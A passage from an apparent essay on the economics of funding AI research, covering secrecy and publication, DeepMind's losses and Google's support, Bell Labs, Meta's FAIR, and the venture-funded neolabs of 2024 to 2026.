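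Publishing the transformer saved Google's rivals time, but secrecy would have worked only as long as its eight inventors stayed, and Californian law doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. Xerox was in a similar position when its Palo Alto laboratory produced the graphical interface that Apple and Microsoft turned into a business. The laboratory also produced the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business and, at least for a time, repaid what the company had spent there. Google, too, profited first from using the transformer to improve what it already sold.

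### How AI labs try to keep their gains

AI companies now publish much less about their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish and had imposed a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that Google would not release the transformer papers for general use today.

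A fall in publication can therefore accompany a growing interest in science, whereas for large companies before 2006 it meant a declining one. The frontier labs publish less while they spend more on research. Secrecy has drawbacks, including for the labs. Many scientists want to publish, and companies that let them find it easier to recruit. Labs that hide the same results from one another also have to pay separately to discover them, which is the waste that worried Arrow. If all the labs publish less, doing basic research still gives a company access to the network Rosenberg described, but there is less to learn there.

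Researchers take secrets with them when they leave, so labs compete on pay. One danger Radical Ventures lists for small labs is that their researchers will leave for established companies offering ten times as much. Companies also pay for knowledge gained elsewhere. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its founder. Fortune (2025) noted that he would bring experience working with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. High pay can keep a discovery inside a company, but it also gives researchers part of the gain, so it raises appropriability less than it seems to.

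Scale may protect a lab better than secrecy does, because a rival that knows how to train a frontier model still needs the compute, and few can pay for it. But the lead doesn't last. According to Fortune (2026), frontier labs pay more for every round of training, while competitors such as the Chinese company Moonshot close the gap for a fraction of the cost through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Arrow anticipated this problem when he wrote that any productive use of information reveals some of it. Even if a lab hides its methods, it has to let customers see a model's answers to earn money from it.

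### Selling a breakthrough

A small lab can't rely on scale, and it may not have the money to turn a discovery into a product. In *Put a price on research breakthroughs*, Alex Wang (2026) proposes a market in discoveries, from which "frontier labs, neolabs, and investors can all win". For example, if a neolab found a method that cut the cost of a $1 billion training run by a tenth, a frontier lab could pay up to $100 million for it and recover the money on a single run. The neolab would then have an income without building a frontier model of its own.

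Arrow explained in 1962 why such sales are difficult. Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it and don't need to pay. The neolab could demonstrate the result and hide the method, for example by letting the buyer test a finished model. But many methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and the buyer can only find out whether this one does by using it. A fee based on the savings would deal with that problem, but the neolab would have to trust the buyer's account of a secret training run.

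Even a demonstration shows the buyer's researchers that the result is possible. Some of them may already be working on it, so a frontier lab might refuse to look at the neolab's method for fear that the neolab will later accuse it of theft.

Arrow thought that buyers who can't judge a particular discovery might offer the average value of similar ones. Labs with the best results would then do better to keep them, and the average would fall. There are also few buyers, since only a handful of companies train models at a scale where such a discovery is worth $100 million. Selling to several of them would spread the benefit, but each would pay less for an advantage its rivals also had.

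For now, a large company that wants a small lab's discovery usually hires the people or buys the company. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi warned that when buyers won't pay for research alone, founders of science-based start-ups have to carry on until they have patents and products. That takes more money and puts more of it at risk, and some would-be founders decide not to start. A neolab that could sell a result after two years would need much less patience from its investors.

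## Research paid for by a profitable parent company

A lab inside a large, profitable company doesn't have to sell its discoveries. The parent pays the lab's salaries from its other earnings and can wait for results as long as its leaders are willing to. DeepMind worked towards general AI this way for years without any outside customers.

### How a parent can afford to wait

The parent company in this arrangement earns much more than it needs to keep going. Such companies usually have few rivals, because competition pushes prices down until the surplus disappears. Managers can pay the surplus to shareholders, expand the business, or spend some of it on research that may never earn anything. Shareholders seldom object to a research budget that makes little difference to profits, and a founder who holds most of the votes can ignore them when they do.

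Gormsen and Huber found that most companies apply a single discount rate to every project, a test that a twenty-year AI project would fail. Projects in central research labs mostly avoid this test. Managers give the lab a yearly sum, often a percentage of sales, and the lab's director picks the projects, so nobody has to estimate how much a project will return or when. But a later manager can cut the budget just as easily, without showing that any of the projects was a bad one.

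Some economists distrust this freedom. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to waste it, especially on bad acquisitions, and that shareholders gain when companies have to pay the cash out. His concern is reasonable, because managers who can fund a great laboratory can also fund foolish takeovers, and outsiders may not be able to tell the good spending from the bad for a decade.

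A threat to the parent's main business may reduce its surplus and, with it, the lab's budget, as happened at Bell Labs. A threat can also make the lab's researchers more valuable to the parent, because it needs them to defend its main product. The lab's budget then grows, but its researchers have less freedom to choose long-term problems, as happened at DeepMind after 2022.

### Bell Labs and IBM

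AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925 and held a monopoly over most American telephone service until 1984. Regulators let it charge prices that covered its costs, including research. Its local telephone companies passed a small percentage of their revenue to the parent, which spent part of it on research. Telephone customers therefore paid for the lab through their bills, and nobody had to show that each discovery had earned back its cost. AT&T was also confident that it would still be running telephone lines in thirty years, so it could expect to use the results. Bell Labs scientists invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for something better than the fragile glass tubes that amplified calls.

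Bell Labs also helped start AI. National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field's funding, traces AI's origins to two papers on chess-playing machines that Claude Shannon, a Bell Labs mathematician, published in 1950. In 1953 Shannon arranged for two young researchers, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, to work with him at the lab. His reputation later helped McCarthy win a $7,500 grant for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its first agenda.

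To settle an antitrust case in 1956, AT&T agreed to stay out of most businesses other than telephone service and to license its existing patents without charge. It couldn't have sold a thinking machine even if Shannon had built one. The settlement made it easy for the company to share its discoveries in computing and gave it little reason to build on them.

Even at Bell Labs, patience depended on individual managers. Its researchers built a machine that recognised spoken digits in the 1950s, work of obvious interest to a telephone company. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive there, published a letter ridiculing the whole field of speech recognition. Bell Labs largely stopped the work until after he retired in 1971, although AT&T's monopoly was secure and the company could afford to continue.

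The monopoly ended in 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle another antitrust case. It kept most of Bell Labs but now had to compete for long-distance customers, and research moved closer to products. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business, with most of the lab, as Lucent. Lucent's sales collapsed after 2000, it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the merged company gave up basic physics. Few of the lab's discoveries after 1984 matched the earlier ones.

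IBM had as much reason as AT&T to be interested in AI, and it could have sold the results. Nathaniel Rochester, one of its leading engineers, co-wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. IBM took McCarthy into its laboratories afterwards, and he expected the company to pursue AI vigorously. But its interest cooled, and an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, according to National Academies Press, although work on checkers and chess programs continued.

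IBM's main business was not under threat in 1960, when it dominated a fast-growing computer market. In 1964 it announced the System/360 family of computers, on which it spent about $5 billion, more than its yearly revenue. Histories of the field usually attribute IBM's retreat from AI research to concerns about sales. The executives who bought computers didn't like hearing that the machines could think, so IBM's salesmen presented computers as obedient calculators. The long wait for a financial return may also have mattered, but the two reasons are hard to separate now. IBM was willing to wait for results it could imagine selling, and it kept funding speech recognition after the American government ended its main programme in the 1970s.

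### DeepMind's losses and who covered them

Google bought DeepMind, a London company with no product, for £400 million in 2014. Until then, DeepMind had lived on modest sums from investors such as Peter Thiel. Its chief executive and co-founder, Demis Hassabis, later described the sale as a way to do pure research independently, without having to make products. DeepMind's accounts, which British law makes public, give an unusually clear record of what the research cost. DeepMind (2016) reported expenses of £38 million for 2014 and £54 million for 2015. The table covers the following years. Turnover is the money DeepMind received for its work, all of it from Google and other companies in the same group.

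| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | none | −£54 million |
| 2016 | £40 million | −£94 million |
| 2017 | £54 million | −£302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | −£470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | −£477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | £44 million |
| 2021 | £1,365 million | £102 million |
| 2022 | £1,081 million | £61 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | £174 million |

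The losses from 2015 to 2019 add up to about £1.4 billion, more than three times the purchase price. Most of the money went to staff. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) put staff and related costs at £104.7 million for 2016, and BNN Bloomberg put staff costs at £398 million for 2018.

Google covered the gap with loans. At the end of 2018 DeepMind had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including £883 million owed to its owner. An independent company in that position would have been close to bankruptcy. DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2020) records that Google Ireland Holdings, another company in the group, cancelled £1.1 billion of loans and interest in 2019. Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) noted that this was enough to cover DeepMind's losses.

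Google funded DeepMind for years but never guaranteed its support for much more than a year at a time, even though the lab's goal might be decades away. Auditors want evidence that a loss-making company can pay its bills, so each year Google gave DeepMind's directors a new written assurance of support for at least twelve months.

Google could easily afford DeepMind's losses. DeepMind's loss in 2019 was less than 2% of the roughly $34 billion profit made by Google's parent, Alphabet. Google also benefited from DeepMind's software, which reduced the energy its data centres use and improved travel-time estimates on Google Maps. Hassabis was less interested in outside income. A DeepMind team of more than 20 people worked for years on using AI to trade in financial markets, at first in talks with the asset manager BlackRock, but former staff say that his attention was elsewhere and the project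 faded away.

DeepMind's 2020 profit was probably not payback on its research. Turnover tripled that year while expenses rose by less than a tenth. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable* (2021) repeated one source's suspicion of "creative accounting", since a company that sells only to its owner can earn whatever the owner decides to pay. The accounts suggest instead that the group began buying DeepMind's research as a service after DeepMind transferred its intellectual property to another group company in October 2019. From 2020 to 2023 turnover was between 6% and 10% higher than expenses every year, as it would be under a contract to pay costs plus a margin. In 2024 it was 19% higher. The profits are therefore almost no evidence of what the research was worth to Google.

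### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders wanted Google's funding without the control that usually comes with it. In 2015 Google reorganised itself as a group of companies under Alphabet, and Hassabis asked for DeepMind to become one of them, as the self-driving car unit Waymo soon did. Senior executives, including Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, opposed this. They considered AI too important to the group for DeepMind to be separated from Google, and pointed out that Google was DeepMind's only customer.

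DeepMind negotiated with Google over independence for years, in talks known as Project Mario. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders announced that they planned to break away. They wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's because they believed no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks and that DeepMind's managers had told the staff in April.

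DeepMind was in a weak position to bargain for independence. In 2017 it took in £54 million and lost £302 million, so an independent DeepMind would have needed somebody to cover a large and growing deficit, and the obvious candidate was the company it was trying to leave. After October 2019 another Alphabet company held its intellectual property, and according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), other companies in the group employed its staff. Its main strength was that its scientists could resign. Google probably had less reason each year to let DeepMind go, because OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown by 2020 that general language models might soon be worth a lot of money.

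### From independent lab to Google's main AI unit

Google declared a "code red" in late 2022, fearing that ChatGPT would hurt its search business. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the Californian AI group that had produced the transformer. He said that combining the researchers into one team backed by Google's computing power would speed up progress. Hassabis became head of the new unit, Google DeepMind. He now had far more people and compute than he would have had under Project Mario, and he had to build Gemini, the model family that Google's products would depend on.

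The change also shows in the company's accounts. Those for 2022 give the mission as "to solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers the year of the merger, drops the aim of solving intelligence and gives the mission as building AI responsibly, benefiting humanity and improving billions of people's lives. Google DeepMind describes its purpose as producing both research breakthroughs and products. The company also paid its owner a dividend of £175 million for 2023, its first return of cash on that scale, though this was much less than the £1.1 billion that Google had written off.

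The merger worked well for a while. Gemini 3 beat its rivals' models in late 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. But in 2026 Google missed three release dates for the follow-up, Gemini 3.5 Pro. In one week of June that year, it also lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

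On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind and became chairman. Google didn't appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports directly to Pichai. Hassabis told staff he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to think about the larger questions, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He also became Alphabet's chief scientist and kept his job at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

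Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with three well-known colleagues. Google is investing in the new company. Dean suggested to The New York Times that he would have more room outside a listed company to make decisions that weren't in the company's purely financial interest, though few people at Google could have had more freedom than he did.

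Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the delays came from a failure to prioritize coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals were pulling ahead in coding. If that is right, the main business was steering the research by then, and coding assistants had to wait because, unlike chatbots, they didn't threaten search. The engineers spoke anonymously at a low moment, and people in a struggling team often say that management backed the wrong project. But a Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve at coding and at agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

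The engineers also feared that Google was absorbing the lab. One called the loss of a separate chief executive a "small step" in a trend already under way. Google's spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a unit can choose its own experiments while somebody else decides what they are for. The reorganisation has not clearly failed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's best released model behind those of at least five competitors in August, but by late October it ranked the new Gemini 4 Carbon first. However, Google had said before the reorganisation that it was already training Gemini 4, so little of the improvement can be credited to the new structure.

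### Meta's FAIR

Facebook, now Meta, opened its AI lab, FAIR, in December 2013 and paid for it with its advertising business. The lab was led by Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, who kept his post as a professor at New York University. FAIR published its work openly. Its researchers created PyTorch, the software now used for much of the world's AI research, and released the first Llama language models in February 2023.

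Within days of that first Llama release, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced a separate product group for generative AI, which took over later versions of Llama. FAIR kept the longer-term research and gradually lost importance. When Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, Zuckerberg responded by hiring the founder of Scale AI and, at the end of June, putting all of Meta's AI work, including FAIR, into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

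In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. The cuts fell on FAIR and on the product and infrastructure teams, but spared the small group of expensive new recruits who were building the next model. Meta told staff in a memo that the cuts would speed up decisions, because a smaller team needs fewer conversations to reach one. The memo didn't mention saving money, which would have been an odd reason for a company that had made a $62 billion profit the year before and was spending even more on data centres and equipment.

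LeCun announced in November that he would leave at the end of the year to found AMI Labs, which would build AI that learns how the physical world works. He said that an independent company could do more with the technology because many of its uses lay outside Meta's business, and that Meta would be a partner. He had argued for years that language models alone would never reach human-level intelligence, while Meta was putting nearly all of its AI money into them. Neither side described the split as a dispute over payback, and it looks more like a disagreement about which research would succeed.

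Zuckerberg can be very patient with losses because he controls a majority of Meta's votes. By the end of 2025, he had let the company's virtual reality and smart glasses division lose more than $70 billion in five years. His control protects the projects he believes in at the time. FAIR had cost far less than that division, but he had lost confidence in it.

### Why some patience lasts longer

AT&T paid for Bell Labs for almost sixty years under one arrangement. DeepMind was a largely separate lab for about nine years, from Google's purchase to the merger with Google Brain, and FAIR had about the same time before Meta's product group took over Llama. That is within the limit of five to ten years that the venture capitalists in Prague gave. Google and Meta put in far more money than a venture fund would have and never needed an exit, but they did not leave their labs undisturbed for much longer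 than a venture fund would have.

AT&T's surplus came from regulation, not its managers' restraint. Regulators had built research into the price of a telephone call, so a new chief executive could leave the lab alone without having to believe in it, until a court case changed that. Google's support for DeepMind depended on a yearly letter and the opinions of a few executives, and Meta's support for FAIR depended largely on Zuckerberg's opinion. A parent company could commit itself to a longer contract, and DeepMind's founders sought a similar commitment, but a parent has little reason to give up control of research that is starting to look valuable.

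By Nelson's reasoning, Google's wide range of products should make it willing to fund research. But that range also makes it hard to leave the researchers alone, because there is always a product that could use their help right away. AT&T had less of this problem because its network changed slowly and nothing was about to replace the telephone.

Frontier AI may also be too expensive for this kind of patronage. Bell Labs paid for scientists and their instruments, but a lab that trains the largest models also needs data centres, which cost enough for shareholders to notice. Alphabet's profit for 2025 was $132 billion, according to InfoCity's *Годовая выручка Google впервые превысила $400 млрд* (2026), and in February 2026 the company planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on data centres and equipment that year. Pichai said the money would go mainly to Google DeepMind and cloud computing,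 according to Banker's *Google планира да удвои разходите си за технологии за изкуствен интелект* (2026). Comparing this spending with a year's profit exaggerates the strain, because data centres last for several years and cloud customers pay for part of them. Still, in 2019 Alphabet could cover DeepMind's whole loss with about a week's profit.

Investors have begun to object. At the end of October 2026 Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value in one day, the largest such fall in its history, after it reported rising infrastructure costs and slower growth in search than analysts had expected. IBTimes UK's *Google Parent Alphabet Bleeds $482B in Single Day* (2026) presented the fall as investors refusing to support unlimited spending on AI. We can't tell from one day's trading how much of the fall came from worry about spending and how much from worry about search, and the two are connected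 because search pays for the data centres. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still control just over half of the votes, so other shareholders can't force them to cut the budget. Brin has come out of retirement to work on Gemini.

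## Venture capital and start-ups without products

An AI lab without a profitable parent usually gets its first money from venture capital funds. These funds have to pay back their own investors after about ten years, but they have still paid for research that might take twenty, first at DeepMind and since 2024 at dozens of start-ups with nothing to sell.

### How a venture fund works

A venture firm raises money for a fund from pension funds, university endowments, rich families and other investors, known as limited partners. The firm's partners choose the start-ups and usually keep about a fifth of the profit. The economist Ramana Nanda (2020) explains in *Financing “Tough Tech” Innovation* that the firm has to invest the money and return the proceeds within a fixed period, usually ten years. It makes its investments in the first few years and can extend the fund by a few years at the end.

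Even at the best venture capital firms, according to Nanda, more than half of the investments lose everything, and one or two produce most of the return. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty start-ups and wants to triple its $100 million. If eleven fail completely and seven only return the money, the other two have to bring in $265 million, more than 26 times what the fund paid for them. The partners therefore turn down safe businesses that might double in value and choose only start-ups that could return many times the investment.

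Firms limit their losses by investing in stages. Nanda compares each round of funding to an experiment, after which the firm can invest again or walk away. In the mid-2000s, cloud computing made these experiments very cheap for software companies, which could rent a few computers and find out quickly whether customers wanted the product. Global venture investment grew more than fivefold between 2010 and 2019, but the share going to health care, computer hardware, and energy and materials fell from over half to under a quarter. Companies in those fields may have to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a full-size prototype before anybody knows whether the technology is good enough.

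Research that pays off after twenty years does badly on all of these counts, and it also misses the fund's deadline. A high discount rate shrinks the present value of a distant return, but a fund that winds up after ten years gets nothing from a payment in year twenty unless it has already sold its stake. The limited partners may be much more patient. Canada's public pension investor had put $280 million into the funds of one firm, Radical Ventures, since 2019, according to BetaKit's *Radical Ventures holds $650-million USD final close for new early-stage AI fund*. A pension fund can wait decades, but money it puts into a venture fund has to come back on the venture fund's schedule.

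### Selling before the research pays off

A venture fund needs an exit, but it can sell its stake before the company earns any money. Suppose a lab has a one-in-ten chance of winning a $10 billion prize in twenty years. A fund that wants 30% a year and has to wait for the prize can pay only about $5 million for the whole lab. But a large company content with 10% a year would pay about $239 million for the same lab after five years, with fifteen still to go. A fund that can count on that sale can pay $64 million today, twelve times as much. The research is no quicker or more likely to succeed, but a more patient owner takes over the rest of the wait. The fund's main risk is then that nobody will want to buy the lab in five years.

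DeepMind's first investors made their money this way. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article for The Economist's magazine 1843, describes how Demis Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman AI. He mostly wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Thiel had told the conference a year earlier that his biggest fear was that such AI would take too long to arrive. DeepMind raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. That total is consistent with the accounts DeepMind (2012) filed, which show that investors had paid £1.99 million above the face value of their shares by September 2011.

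Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, or about £400 million. Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors earned a return of 5,000%, which turns £1 into £51. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* dates the first funding to 1 February 2011, and DeepMind's *Audited Financial Statements* (2015) show that its investors' representatives left the board on 24 January 2014. A 51-fold increase over those three years is about 270% a year (the cube root of 51 is about 3.7), roughly nine times the return venture investors usually ask for.

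Only the first investors can have made fifty-one times their money. DeepMind's accounts show that shareholders had put in a total of £41.4 million by the end of 2013. Fifty-one times that would be £2.1 billion, five times what Google paid. Investors must have made less than ten times their money on average, because the founders and staff also owned shares. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, says in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, which would have been worth roughly £4 million.

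Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed to sell. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. A book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, describes growing money problems. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Hassabis disliked spending time raising money, and he chose Google mainly because it could promise enough compute, although Facebook had offered more money.

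The accounts are consistent with both versions. DeepMind had £32 million in the bank at the end of 2013 and had lost about £6.6 million that year, so it could have carried on at the same size for almost five years. But it spent £38 million in 2014, its first year under Google, which suggests its cash was far too little for the lab Hassabis wanted.

DeepMind had made no progress towards payback when its investors sold it to Google, which covered the losses that followed. One very successful sale is also weak evidence of how often such investments succeed. Vicarious, a Californian company founded in 2010 with much the same goal, raised well over $100 million from investors including Thiel's firm, but Alphabet bought it in 2022 for about $100 million.

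### The neolabs of 2024 to 2026

Investors now put several hundred times as much into a new lab as they first put into DeepMind. The number of such labs depends on the definition. The Economist counts 29 neolabs, which were founded within about two years and have raised $23 billion in total. Singh adds that only slightly more than half had published any code. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40, which had raised $40 billion. The highest count, 119, comes from Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, whose report appears in Chinese in Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). It includes labs working on robots and scientific discovery, and puts the total raised since 2024 at $94.3 billion. The average lab raised about $790 million in both The Economist's count and Leonis's.

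The five labs below have each raised at least $1 billion.

| Lab | Start | Money raised | Proposed research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | about $8 billion | Superhuman AI that is safe, drawing on neglected features of the brain |
| AMI Labs | late 2025 | about $1 billion | Models that learn how the physical world works |
| Ineffable Intelligence | late 2025 | $1.1 billion | Systems that learn from their own experience |
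| Flapping Airplanes | January 2026 | about $1.2 billion | Models that need far less training data |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | Automated experiments, beginning with AI research itself |

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI and intends to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability. He has said little about the method. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* quotes him as saying that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". SSI raised its first $1 billion within four months and had raised about $3 billion in total by 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia invested another $5 billion in July 2026. SSI had mainly used Google's chips until then, and the deal will give it about ten times as much compute, using Nvidia's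 chips. Most of SSI's money has therefore come from a supplier that can earn some of it back by selling chips, even if the research fails.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Language models learn mostly from things people have written, which Silver calls a fossil fuel. He wants systems that try things and learn from the results, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it mastered chess by playing itself. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, or first round of funding, the largest by any European company at the time, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. The British government's Sovereign AI fund invested alongside Sequoia, Nvidia and Google. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which is also pursuing alternatives to language models, raised its first funding, $1.03 billion, in March 2026.

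The founders of Flapping Airplanes are much less famous. Ben Spector was a graduate student at Stanford, his brother Asher had just finished a doctorate there, and Aidan Smith was 21. When they raised $180 million in January 2026, they had 11 employees, one of them an 18-year-old still in high school. People learn from far less data than today's models, and the founders want to build models that need as little. Asher Spector told TechCrunch that a model that used data a million times more efficiently would be about a million times easier to put to work in the economy, according to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*. The company is also writing software that keeps graphics processors busier, which would be useful much sooner.

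Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop intends to automate what its founders call the experimental loop, in which a researcher proposes a hypothesis, tests it, judges the result and learns from it. According to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), the company had run more than 5,000 automatic improvement cycles by December and was sharing early results with a few other businesses. Dean's funding announcement included no product or launch date. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, doubts that Discovery Loop belongs among the AGI labs, because it thinks the company will probably use other companies' models to automate research before training its own.

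### Whether venture money has become patient

Investors often describe neolabs as a return to patience. *Better Wings*, in which Google's venture fund GV explains its stake in Flapping Airplanes, argues that a new way of building AI takes a first-rate team years of work. In *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, David Cahn of Sequoia, another backer, said he was interested in 22-year-olds who would spend a decade pursuing AGI. Dave Munichiello of GV wanted to know whether founders were "in it for 10 years" or had four houses to pay for.

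These investors have reasons to sound patient, because they want researchers to join their companies and other investors to buy in later. Ten years is also the ordinary life of a venture fund, so a fund that invested from 2026 would normally close around 2036. Real patience would mean accepting research that is unlikely to pay off before the fund closes, and FutureSearch's forecasts suggest that some investors have done so. FutureSearch estimated when each of six neolabs would first have one of the world's top five models. Its middle estimates included April 2031 for SSI, October 2036 for Ineffable, January 2038 for Discovery Loop and June 2039 for AMI Labs.

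The forecasts are very uncertain. FutureSearch's range for AMI Labs runs from September 2030 to never, and a ranking made up mostly of language models is a poor measure of a lab that is building something else. A neolab could also earn money long before it has a top-five model. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 with no product and has since released Tinker, a tool for adapting AI models.

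Leonis Capital thinks the wait between a breakthrough and a product has become shorter. In ordinary hard technology, such as batteries, a company that has made a discovery still has to build factories and satisfy regulators. An AI lab can offer a breakthrough to customers within months, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. If that is right, a fund can back years of uncertain research without changing its deadline, as long as the breakthrough comes in time, but nobody can predict when it will come. Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also raise money for years before they have a product. Biotech investors can follow a drug through standard clinical trials and decide at each one whether to continue. Neolabs have no such sequence of tests, and a secretive one like SSI gives outsiders almost nothing to judge.

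FutureSearch sees a second problem with the view that these investors are patient. If AI soon becomes able to improve itself, the established labs will probably benefit first, because they have far more compute and money. People who invest in neolabs must therefore expect progress in language models to level off and another approach to take over, perhaps in ten years or more. That belief would be awkward for a venture fund, which would have to close around the time the investment started to pay off.

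Investors can back a neolab without being sure which approach will win. GV points out that firms with stakes in the established labs are also backing Flapping Airplanes, and for them a neolab is partly insurance. A neolab can also do well without overtaking the frontier labs if one of them buys its method or the whole company.

### Talent, resale and acquisition

The less flattering explanation is that investors are paying for people and expect to sell their stakes to somebody else. Leonis argues that neolab funding works much like an auction for researchers who leave the big companies. With no revenue to examine, investors look at who founded the lab, who has agreed to join and who else is investing. A popular funding round then becomes a reason to charge more in the next one. Kotite and Rosenberg, partners at Radical Ventures, say much the same of SSI in *The Rise of NeoLabs*, though approvingly.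 In their view, what mattered was the people Sutskever had assembled and what they were pursuing, rather than anything SSI had demonstrated.

Investors may be rational to bid heavily for start-ups without products. Few people have trained a frontier model, and large companies have offered some of them more than $300 million. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות*, describes a seed round of $100 million or $200 million as a way to lock in five to ten leading researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta can hire them. The team's value doesn't depend on its research succeeding, because a company that needs researchers may pay for the team anyway.

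Investors in a start-up without a product can make quick gains on paper. Flapping Airplanes was valued at $1.5 billion in January 2026 and a reported $6 billion nine months later, when it raised another $1 billion. It still had nothing on sale, but its first investors' shares were worth three to four times what they had paid, depending on whether the $6 billion includes the new money. Thiel waited three years for his gain at DeepMind, but he received cash. Flapping Airplanes' investors can't be sure of any until they find a buyer or the company lists on a stock market.

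Investors may also be less committed than the size of a round suggests. The Financial Times has reported that they pay some of the announced sums in stages, so a lab that announces $1 billion may have much less in the bank, and its investors may be able to stop paying if the early work disappoints. Staged payment is sensible, and Nanda's account of venture capital would lead us to expect it, but it makes a large round weaker evidence of patience.

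In *The Virgin Unicorns*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) argues that investors have gone too far. In May 2026 he counted twelve AI labs that were each valued at more than $1 billion but had no product or revenue. They had raised over $29 billion, and their combined valuation was close to $130 billion, more than that of Ford and General Motors together. He asks why sophisticated investors are writing "growth-stage checks to pre-companies". A growth-stage investment normally comes after a start-up has found customers, when the main question is how fast it can expand. Investors who commit such large sums before that point lose most of the benefit of starting with a cheap experiment.

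One great success could still justify the price. If one of Etzioni's twelve labs reached Anthropic's listing value of roughly $1.5 trillion in ten years and the other eleven became worthless, an investor who had bought the same fraction of all twelve at May's prices would have 11.5 times the original investment. If later share sales halved the investor's ownership, the multiple would be nearly six, or about 19% a year, which is a decent return but below what venture investors usually ask for at this stage. Without a success on Anthropic's scale, the twelve would probably be a bad investment as a group.

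The record of the previous generation of model start-ups is not encouraging. S&P Global (2026) revisited a list of 14 leading generative AI start-ups from two years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already ahead, still dominated fundraising. Of the ten that had raised the most by the start of 2024, three had since gone bankrupt, been hollowed out or lost their teams to a larger company. In this last kind of deal, known as an "acqui-hire", the larger company hires the team and usually pays the start-up for a licence, but does not buy the start-up.

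Inflection AI, which Mustafa Suleyman started after leaving DeepMind and Google, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a chatbot. Nine months later Microsoft hired him and most of his staff and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Adept, which two of the researchers who wrote the transformer paper helped found, was building AI that could operate other software. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and about two-thirds of its employees, and reportedly paid around $330 million for a licence. According to press reports, investors in both companies got roughly their money back or made a small profit. Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran short of cash, and its founder left in March 2024. New investors rescued it that summer, and S&P Global thinks it is now recovering.

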